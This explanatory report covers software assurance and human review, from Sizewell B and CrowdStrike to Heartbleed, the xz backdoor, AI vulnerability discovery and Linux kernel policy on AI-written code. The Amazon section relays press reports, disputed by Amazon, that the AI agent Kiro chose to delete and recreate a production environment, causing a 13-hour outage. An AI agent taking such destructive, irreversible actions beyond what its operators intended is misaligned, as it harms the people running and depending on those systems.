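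TS 22440 matters more for AI-written code than tool classes T1 to T3 do. Its scope, as given on the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. Slides from June 2026 by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. TS 22440 is still a draft. The comment period for its third part, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. For now, developers who want to use a coding model have to work with T1 to T3 and agree on the details with their assessor.

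### Independent analysis at Sizewell B

Nuclear operators have their own standards, including IEC 61513 for control and protection systems, which IEC (2026) revised for the first time since 2011. Britain's regulator has also expected checks independent of the software's supplier. Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor, was an early large test of that policy.

Sizewell B's primary protection system is a set of computers that shut down the reactor if measurements become dangerous. It has four separate channels, which Wilson calls guardlines in *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, and each takes its own readings. The system shuts down the reactor when two of the four channels call for it, so one broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one by itself.

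Voting does not help if the channels share a software error, because they will all fail together. Sizewell B therefore has a secondary protection system that does not depend on computers. In the tank example, the relief valve has the same role.

In 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate had also published its requirements. Neither Nuclear Electric nor the supplier, Westinghouse, could clear the software for use by certifying it themselves.

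A separate team analyzed the code with MALPAS, a set of tools from British defense research for static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reports on the work. In the most demanding MALPAS analysis, analysts write down what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. The tool then checks whether the code always produces the second condition when the first one holds.

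For example, a procedure might have to request a shutdown whenever a valid pressure reading exceeds a limit. If the code skipped the comparison while a maintenance flag was set, the analysis would reveal a path where the pressure is high but the procedure does not request a shutdown. Ordinary tests would miss this unless someone thought to test high pressure during maintenance. But people still had to write the conditions, so the analysis could not catch a wrong limit that they copied from the specification.

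The analysis also began after the program had been written. Analysts who start at that stage can find mistakes, but they cannot easily simplify a complicated design. They also have to understand code that was not written with their methods in mind, as they would with much AI-written code.

### Comparing the source with the chips

Analyzing source code is of little use if the program the computer runs doesn't match it. In 1992, two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, presented a method for showing that the source code was equivalent to the contents of the memory chips. The method is to translate both into a common mathematical form and prove that they do the same thing. DO-178C has a narrower version of this check at level A, for instructions that the compiler adds.

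Because of this comparison, the engineers did not have to trust the compiler. A coding model's output is harder to check this way because a request to a language model, unlike source code, usually does not define exactly what the program should do. Somebody first has to write a precise specification to compare the model's code with.

### Production excellence and confidence-building

British nuclear practice divides the evidence for safety software into two parts. "Production excellence" means that the supplier developed the software well and followed the relevant standards. "Independent confidence-building measures" are further tests and analyses by people outside the supplier. The two parts protect against different problems, since a careful process can still produce a mistake and an outside team cannot check everything in a finished program.

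MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* describes how EDF, which operates Britain's nuclear plants, applies the scheme. The confidence-building measures must include static analysis for software in Class 1, the highest safety class, and normally include it for Class 2. For Class 1, EDF also uses a tool, sold by MathWorks, that can prove the absence of certain run-time errors, such as a number overflowing its storage. Such a proof would cover the kind of overflow that let the Therac-25 skip its turntable check, but it does not show that a reactor shuts down at the right pressure.

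The independent work takes a lot of time because people have to interpret the results. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, analyzed 165,785 lines of code from a mature and widely used industrial control product. Its tool looked for only eight kinds of defect and initially reported 2,462 findings, or about 15 per thousand lines. Not all of these were confirmed faults, but reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take one engineer more than 600 hours, not counting the time to correct any faults.

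A supplier can reasonably object that the product has run for years without trouble and that changing it might introduce new faults. The assessor can reply that a protection system spends nearly all its time waiting, so years of service may include very few real demands. The assessor has the better argument for any function the service record does not cover, and the regulator can enforce that position by withholding consent.

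Britain still uses this approach for new reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reported that the engineering company Atkins would independently analyze the protection software for Hinkley Point C and had to finish before fuel was loaded. Atkins planned a trial analysis first and expected the project to be the largest formal proof ever done with MALPAS. It also held exclusive rights to use the tool, so an operator that wants a MALPAS analysis can buy it only from Atkins.

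AI-written protection software would need the same independent analysis, because the analysts examine the finished program regardless of who or what wrote it. If a supplier used a model to write more code faster, the added cost of analysis could cancel out the savings on programming.

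## The CrowdStrike outage and AI-assisted changes at Amazon

Most of the software that hospitals, airlines and payment companies use day to day doesn't need outside consent of the kind Nuclear Electric had to get from the inspectorate before using the software at Sizewell B. It has no safety integrity level or other grade under any safety standard, so the company that runs it decides what to check before a change goes live.

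On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US security company, made Windows computers around the world crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected computers at more than 8 million. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment, although CrowdStrike's product is neither aviation nor medical software.

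### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that looks for signs of attack on a customer's computer. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel and starts while the computer is still booting. Windows can close an ordinary program that tries to read memory it isn't allowed to, but the same mistake in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

New releases of the sensor contain code. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe new patterns of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash.

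1. In February 2024, a new release gave the sensor a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for this feature, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. During testing and in the first live updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor never needed the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
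3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns. One of them had a specific criterion in the 21st field.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the mismatch the other way round, saying that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. The two accounts are compatible because the update contained 21 criteria and the sensor had only 20 values to compare them with.

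Before release, an automated validator checked the file against the definitions, which called for 21 fields. The file matched, but the definitions described the sensor incorrectly. A test of the 737 MAX software could similarly pass against a wrong requirement. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested the feature, but with only one sample pattern, and it did not run each later pattern on a real sensor before sending it out.

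### How a data file escaped the checks on code

New sensor releases went through functional tests, stress tests and a Microsoft certification program. The certification tests used whatever pattern files were current at the time, so they could not cover a file written months later. CrowdStrike classed the pattern files as "configuration data", not code, and released them without first trying them on a small group of customers.

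CrowdStrike treated pattern files more lightly than code because they exist to let the company respond to new attacks quickly, without changing the sensor's code. But the file behind the outage controlled what a program in the kernel did next, so a mistake in it could do as much damage as a mistake in the code. A hazard analysis would have started from that damage, and the difference between code and data would have mattered much less.

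Human review of the July file would probably not have helped, because the file matched its definition. Review was more likely to catch the problem in February. A reviewer who compared the new code with the definitions could have counted the fields, and one who carefully read the lookup code could have noticed that it never checked for the end of the list. Running the July file on one ordinary Windows computer would very likely have exposed the problem too.

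CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added the missing check to the sensor. Its build tools now compare the two counts, and new tests put a specific criterion in every field. The company also began testing every new pattern. Patterns that pass go to a small group of machines and then to larger ones, with a wait at each stage, and CrowdStrike can withdraw a pattern that causes trouble. Customers gained more control over when they receive these files. Two outside security companies started reviewing the sensor's code. Most of the changes were to automated checks and the release process, and none required a named person to approve each file.

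### What happened at Amazon

AI had no reported part in the CrowdStrike failure. The press has linked AI coding tools to several outages at Amazon, but the company disputes much of the reporting.

The first reports concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 and said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself. The later reports concerned the shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed the Financial Times' account of four serious incidents in one week, and NDTV relayed details that Business Insider had found in internal documents.

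Amazon answered the AWS reports in a public statement, and Amazon answered the reports about the shopping site in another.

| Subject | What the press reported | What Amazon replied |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system was down for 13 hours | A misconfigured role, which was a user error, disrupted one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
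| A second AWS outage | Employees said AI tools had played a part in another recent disruption | No second event affected AWS; it happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| Shopping site, March 2 | The AI assistant Q contributed to wrong delivery times, about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | In one incident, which Amazon did not date, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki |
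| Shopping site, March 5 | Someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| A wider pattern | A briefing named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025; the reference disappeared before the meeting | The incidents were separate and unrelated |
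| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

The two accounts of the December outage are closer than they look. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times' sources describe an agent that took a destructive step, and Amazon describes an access setting that made the step possible, but neither describes faulty code written by AI. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool with the same access could have done the same damage. That risk is also a good reason not to give such access to an agent, which can act before anyone has time to object.

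Amazon specifically denies that AI wrote the faulty code in the March incident, and the published details do not contradict this. "AI-assisted changes" could mean code written by a model or changes a person made on a model's advice. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon also says the engineer acted on inaccurate advice from an AI tool. The deleted reference suggests that someone at Amazon suspected a wider pattern, but it does not show that an investigation had confirmed one.

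Amazon has a commercial interest in defending Kiro, which it sells to its cloud customers, and much of the reporting depends on unnamed employees and documents that the public cannot inspect. The best-supported conclusion is that an agent had too much access in December and that an engineer followed bad advice in March. Reading code would have done little to prevent either problem. A colleague who had to approve the deletion might have stopped it, and Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

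### Who had to approve changes

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Business Insider described a different rule, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing one of these systems. They also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system checked the changes against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction" and described the measures as temporary. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell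 also wrote that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

As described, the reset applied to particular systems, regardless of who made a change or what tools they used. Amazon could therefore have required two reviewers for changes to its most important systems and still truthfully denied a new rule for engineers who use AI. This would reconcile Amazon's denial with Business Insider's report, but not with the Financial Times' account of senior approval.

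Grading by system is also the better policy. A rule for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers reporting how they used AI, and it exempts dangerous changes written by hand. Amazon's Tier-1 label works like a criticality level, except that Amazon defines it and can change it at any time.

The March 5 outage shows a weakness in any such rule, because the change went live without going through the formal approval process that already existed. An approval rule is much stronger if the deployment software blocks any change without a recorded approval.

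A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, and it is unclear how much of it Amazon kept. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Amazon revised its role guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. Rewarding engineers for using AI gives them a reason to accept its output quickly, so this change might also improve review.

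### What the law requires

EU law regulates how some of these companies manage changes, but it rarely specifies who must review the changes. The strictest rules are for finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. The detailed rules under the act also require approvers to be independent of the people who request or carry out the change, but do not require them to read the code.

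A 2024 regulation that implements the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers, online marketplaces and managed security companies to document changes and, depending on the risk, to test and assess them before they go live. The regulation explicitly covers configuration changes, so a company could not exempt a file like CrowdStrike's by calling it data. It does not require a named person to approve each change. Products such as the Falcon sensor are also subject to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

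The US has no general rule that a competent person must review changes to an online service. Bank examiners look at how banks manage changes, and federal rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records, but neither makes code review mandatory.

### Approval, staged release and rollback

These companies therefore mostly choose their own safeguards. They can require human approval before a change, release it in stages, or automatically roll back to the previous version when something goes wrong.

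Human approval is the only one of these that can stop a bad change before it affects any live system. A reviewer can also ask whether the change should be made at all. But approval takes time, and AI tools leave reviewers less time for each change. Amazon's reset dealt with this by requiring a second reviewer for only a few hundred systems.

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines first and watches what happens before continuing. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8 million machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. The crashes came soon after the file arrived, so even a short wait would have prevented the rest.

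Staged release is much weaker against faults that appear late or only under unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026, citing the company's initial report. A fix Microsoft released in July contained an error that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused the outage, and no company could reasonably wait that long between stages. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes that people had reviewed and tested the software in the usual way.

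Automatic rollback needs a measurement that reveals the fault. An online shop might restore the previous version whenever the share of failed checkouts doubles within five minutes. This would catch a broken payment button, but it might miss wrong delivery times, because customers could complete their orders without noticing the error. The choice of measurements therefore deserves as much review as the code.

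Rollback also needs a system that still works well enough to accept the old version. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within hours, but a computer that crashes every time it starts may not be able to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and roughly 99% of the sensors were back online after about ten days. An agent that deletes an environment creates a similar problem, since restoring the old code does not bring back deleted data. Recovering the data requires a backup that the agent could not delete.

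### Effects that cannot be undone

Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Whether rollback can replace some prior review depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and quickly someone can undo a failure's effects on people.

If a shop's website shows the wrong color or fails to load for five minutes, the company can restore the old version and most customers can try again. It may reasonably prefer losing some sales to having people read every change. In Tyler, by contrast, the Therac-25 radiation machine delivered a massive overdose in less than a second. Restoring an earlier version of the software might have protected the next patient, but it could not have undone the first patient's overdose. A staged release would not have solved the problem either, because the first stage would still have put patients at risk.

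Within a single online service, too, some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A bank can refund a duplicate charge, although the customer may miss a rent payment in the meantime. If it publishes account details by mistake, it cannot make them private again once strangers have seen them. Even if a web company relies on rollback for page layout changes, it should require human approval before any change that deletes data, widens access or releases private information.

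The harm an outage causes also depends on how customers use the service. An hour without a messaging service is a nuisance in most offices, but in a hospital it could delay an urgent test result. The messaging company can undo its change, but that does not reverse the harm to the patient, and the company may not know that the hospital depends on it. Either the hospital must have another way to send urgent results, or the company must treat its service as more critical than an ordinary office tool.

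## Shared libraries: Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Open-source developers usually have no list of who uses their library, whereas an online service has a list of its customers, even if it doesn't know which of them are hospitals. Anyone may copy the library's code into a product without telling its developers, and that product may become part of another one. The library's importance depends on how widely other people choose to use it.

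Few records exist of those decisions. The essay *the mismeasure of open source* (2026), by a developer who collects data on open-source projects, gives the example of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks. One count showed about 10,000 downloads a year, but curl has some 20 billion installations. The count was accurate for the few channels that publish figures, but most copies come inside operating systems and other products, and nobody reports those to a central register.

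### A request that claims more than it sends

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for websites, email and many other services. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a flaw, known as Heartbleed, in a minor feature named the Heartbeat Extension. The feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, which the other computer sends back.

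The request contains data and a number that gives the data's length. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) explains that OpenSSL used this number without checking it against the data it received. The table shows what happens if the number is false.

| | Ordinary request | Malicious request |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent | "bird" (4 bytes) | "bird" (4 bytes) |
| Length claimed | 4 | 500 |
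| Reply from a vulnerable server | "bird" | "bird" and the next 496 bytes of the server's memory |
| Reply from a corrected server | "bird" | None |

Those 496 bytes might include a password or part of the private key that a website uses to prove its identity. A single request could obtain about 64 kilobytes. The fix added a check that discards any request whose claimed length exceeds its data.

A second OpenSSL developer reviewed the new feature before merging it and missed the flaw. The project had only a handful of developers at the time, most of them volunteers. They added the code on December 31, 2011, and released it in March 2012, so the flaw was in public releases for just over two years.

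Human review failed here, but it could have worked. A reviewer who checked where the length came from could have seen the error, and the extension's specification already required programmers to discard requests with a false length. Testing was a more reliable way to find the error. Even at level D, DO-178C requires tests with abnormal inputs, and a false length is an obvious one. Durumeric and colleagues later identified vulnerable servers by sending each a single malformed request that exposed no private memory. OpenSSL's developers could have run the same test before the release.

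### How far Heartbleed reached

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before the first full scan. The researchers calculated the upper figure from their findings that 60% of the encrypted sites supported the extension and that 91% of those ran server software known to be vulnerable. Netcraft's web survey found the extension enabled on only 17.5% of encrypted sites, but that survey was not limited to the most popular ones.

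The flaw also affected mail servers, databases, private networking software and more than 70 models of embedded devices and software packages. Few of these products needed the Heartbeat Extension, but their operators could not turn it off in a settings file. They had to install a new version or recompile OpenSSL without the feature.

Rollback is a poor substitute for checking a library like this in advance, because installing the correction stopped the leak but could not make a stolen key secret again. Sites also had to replace their keys and the certificates issued for them. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which left them no safer. The researchers found no attacks from before the disclosure in traffic records from four networks, though these are a small sample of the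 internet.

### How a contributor took over xz

Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but someone with the authority to publish xz releases planted the xz backdoor deliberately. xz is an open-source program for compressing files, and other programs use its library, liblzma. In 2024, two releases contained hidden code that appeared to give an attacker access through SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux computer remotely.

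For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on xz. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, with authority to accept changes into the project, and began publishing its releases. When the first compromised version came out in February 2024, Jia Tan had more than two years of apparently good work on record. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

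An open-source project normally keeps its source code in a public repository and publishes a package for each release, which people tend to assume matches the repository. With xz, most of the harmful code was in the repository, disguised as test files, but the instructions that activated it were only in the release packages. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) put it, looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss". The organizations that assemble Linux distributions (complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel) often start from the release packages, so they received the working backdoor.

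OpenSSH, the program the backdoor targeted, does not use liblzma directly. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The systemd library depended on liblzma, so the modified versions of OpenSSH loaded liblzma too. Neither OpenSSH's developers nor Collin had chosen to connect the two.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the xz update and 0.807 seconds after it. A memory-checking tool had also produced unexplained errors. He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself and published his findings on March 29. By then the compromised versions were mostly in prerelease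 versions of Linux distributions. Freund said he was not a security researcher. No rule required anyone to investigate a half-second delay, so it was lucky that he did.

### What a reviewer could have seen

The one real clue in the xz repository was that no test in the first compromised release used the new test files, as Freund found. A careful reviewer could have asked what the files were for, but Jia Tan would have been the person answering. People also cannot read compressed files directly, and a compression library has good reasons to keep damaged ones for testing.

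Reviewers could not have found the missing instructions by reading the repository. Someone had to rebuild the release package from the repository and compare it with the published one. Reproducible builds apply the same idea to finished programs. Independent people build a program from the same source and check that their results are identical. They have to start from the repository, because two distributions that both built xz from the compromised package could have produced identical copies of the backdoor and passed the check. Nuclear Electric's engineers made a similar check at Sizewell B when they compared the source code with the contents of the memory chips.

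The other weakness was that one person could publish a release alone. A project could share that authority by requiring two maintainers to approve each release. For xz, the second maintainer would have been Collin, who had reason to trust Jia Tan after two years of collaboration. The rule would be much stronger if the second person came from a different organization and had to rebuild the package before approving it. Requiring only that a named person accept each release would not have stopped the backdoor, because Jia Tan could have signed.

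### What AI found in long-reviewed code

Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and some flaws last much longer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic initially gave access to roughly 50 organizations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), so few outsiders could test the claim.

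*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's method for finding software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw. Copies of the model then examine different files on an isolated computer, reading the code for possible flaws and running the program to check them. A separate tool that detects memory errors confirms many of the findings, and a final copy of the model removes trivial reports.

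One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that many browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can hold slice numbers up to 65,535, but FFmpeg also uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a few slices, but an attacker could make one with so many that a real slice received the number 65,535, causing FFmpeg to write data outside its reserved memory.

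The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic said automated tests had run the faulty line five million times (reported in PiunikaWeb, 2026). A coverage tool would have counted that line as tested, although none of the tests used the one value that would have exposed the flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

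A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was more serious because it let an attacker crash machines over a network. The flaw combined two errors. One was a missing check that is normally harmless, so a reviewer who noticed it might reasonably have left it alone. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others.

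The evidence from outside Anthropic varies a good deal.

| Finding | Model | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw | Mythos Preview | FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic for working patches |
| Three more FFmpeg flaws | Mythos Preview | Anthropic reports that version 8.1 fixes them |
| 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw | Mythos Preview | Anthropic reports that a patch now exists |
| 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw | Mythos Preview, according to Carlini | FreeBSD issued a security advisory that credits Carlini "using Claude" |
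| 112 flaws in the Firefox browser | Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | Anthropic reports that all were confirmed as real |
| Thousands of others | Mythos Preview | Contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports; over 99% of all findings had no patch in April |

The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* questioned which model had found the FreeBSD flaw, because the advisory named only "Claude". An update to the post says Carlini confirmed it was Mythos Preview. The dispute concerns credit for the discovery, and FreeBSD's advisory is good evidence that the flaw was real.

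The claim about thousands of flaws was much less certain in April. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports. That is encouraging, but Anthropic hired the contractors, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than a maintainer's decision to fix the code.

The confirmed cases show that an AI search can find old flaws that human reviewers and automated tests missed. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model would detect a wrong requirement or a backdoor like the one in xz, where the code did what its author intended.

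Each finding also creates work for a maintainer, who has to understand the report and accept a fix. Anthropic has people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming projects, but says it may eventually have to relax this requirement. Some maintainers already have too many reports to handle. According to *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026), the only maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, stepped down in 2025. He had earlier announced he would stop handling confidential security reports because the unpaid work had become a part-time job.

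### Scoring libraries by their activity

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation funded a census to find other neglected projects that many people depended on. In 2015, the census ranked 428 projects on a scale of 1 to 13. xz received a 6 and appeared on row 254, although a reviewer had written, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious."

The largest part of the census score, up to 5 points, was for projects with no contributors in the past year. xz had five contributors on record, but one exhausted person did nearly all the work. Jia Tan's arrival made the project look healthier by this measure. The census was right about several other projects, including libexpat, which received the maximum score, then got funding and now has active maintainers.

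The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a newer measure, the criticality score. A score near 0 means least critical and a score near 1 means most critical. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ[αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))]

Here S is a measured value, such as the number of contributors, α is its weight, and T is a threshold beyond which a higher value adds nothing. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 contributors to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

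The Securing Critical Projects Working Group's documentation, *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)*, includes data for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. The last column shows what each signal adds to the sum.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Kubernetes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
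| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 |
| Contributors' organizations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 |
| Commits (recorded changes) per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 |
| Mentions in other projects' commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 |

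The contributions add up to 8.424 and the weights to 8.5, so the score is 8.424 / 8.5, or 0.991.

Only the last signal is meant to measure reach, and it does so indirectly, by counting how often programmers mention the project when they record a change. Most of the others measure how active the project is. OpenSSF (2023) acknowledges that the score "primarily measures activity, not necessarily criticality" and that many critical projects have low scores.

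Suppose a 20-year-old library works well and has not needed a change for 15 months. It has three contributors from one organization, 1,000 mentions, and no recent releases or discussion. Its criticality score would be about 0.25, even if every bank in the world used it. The published lists of scores also cover only projects on GitHub, so they omit important older software. A low score is therefore a bad reason to exempt a library from review. Nor does a high score, even one close to 1, make human code review mandatory for a project.

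### Product categories in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a binding law that covers software and connected hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU, except medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. The act sorts products by their main function.

| Category | Examples | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
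|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most software | Its own assessment is enough |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems | Its own assessment, if it fully applies recognized standards or an equivalent; otherwise an outside assessment |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual computers | An outside assessment or a European certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A European certificate where the European Commission requires one; otherwise the same as class II |

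One criterion for these categories of important products is that a product's function could "disrupt, control or cause damage to a large number of other products". But the act applies this criterion to kinds of product, and does not list compression libraries or general encryption libraries. A product also does not count as important just because it contains an important component. The manufacturer of an open-source product in one of the important categories can carry out its own assessment, as long as the technical documentation is public.

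Most volunteer projects fall outside these rules because they do not make money from their software. The act has lighter duties for open-source stewards, organizations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, encourage developers to report and fix vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The article on stewards applies from December 11, 2027, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*. A steward must be a legal entity, so a volunteer who maintains a library alone, as Collin did for years, would not qualify.

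The act requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but it does not require them or stewards to have a person read the code. Even outside assessors rely on technical documents, test evidence and samples of critical parts.

Companies that put an open-source library into a product must take care that it does not compromise the product's security, much as medical-device makers must for SOUP. The act suggests checking whether the library gets regular security updates, looking for it in vulnerability databases, or running additional tests. In early March 2024, xz would probably have passed the first two checks, since it had a recent release and no database yet listed the backdoor. A company that finds a vulnerability must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written, which could give small projects some of the help they lack.

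The act could also make reach easier to measure. Manufacturers must keep a list of the components in their software, and EU authorities may collect these lists to study which libraries Europe depends on. That would be better evidence than download counts. But the lists only have to include the components a product uses directly, so they could miss a library like liblzma, which OpenSSH used only through another library.

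## The Linux kernel's rules for AI-written code

The Linux kernel is harder to take over than xz was, because most changes to it pass through several people before a release. It is also far more widely used than most libraries, running Android phones, most web servers and a lot of industrial equipment. In 2026 its developers adopted a policy on AI-written code, argued about one part of it in July, and dropped that part in October.

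### From patch to release

A programmer who wants to change the kernel writes a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. The programmer emails it to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the relevant subsystem, or part of the kernel. Anyone on the list can comment, and authors often send several revised versions. A subsystem maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to their own copy of the kernel, known as a tree. Every nine or ten weeks Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel in 1991 and still leads it, spends two weeks merging the maintainers' trees. About seven weekly test versions follow before the release.

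The AI policy itself took this route. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, submitted the text in December 2025. The record of the change (Levin, 2025) has his sign-off, followed by that of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation. Torvalds merged Corbet's tree on February 10, 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and the policy came out with Linux 7.0 in April.

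A sign-off is a line with "Signed-off-by" followed by a person's name and email address. The signer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement the project adopted in 2004. In it, signers confirm that they wrote the change, took it from work under a suitable license, or received it unaltered from someone who certified the same thing. Maintainers also sign off on changes they pass along, so the record shows who handled each change.

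The certificate covers origin and licensing. It contains no promise that the code works or that the signer has tested it. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records that a named person has examined the change on technical grounds and thinks it should go in. A patch to the AI policy that Corbet (2026) posted in July had sign-offs from its author and from Corbet, and "Reviewed-by" lines from three other developers. But many changes reach a release without any "Reviewed-by" line.

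### How the policy came about

In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, replied that the kernel already accepted plenty of material generated by ordinary tools, such as reformatted code and unit tests, without asking contributors to disclose it.

The argument became more heated over a patch Levin submitted to Linux 6.15. A language model had written all of it, including the description, and Levin had not disclosed this. The code worked but made the kernel slower, and neither review nor testing caught the problem, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Torvalds admitted that nobody had reviewed the patch properly, partly because it had no label. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that developers feared people would submit patches they did not understand,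 and that these would contain more subtle bugs than usual.

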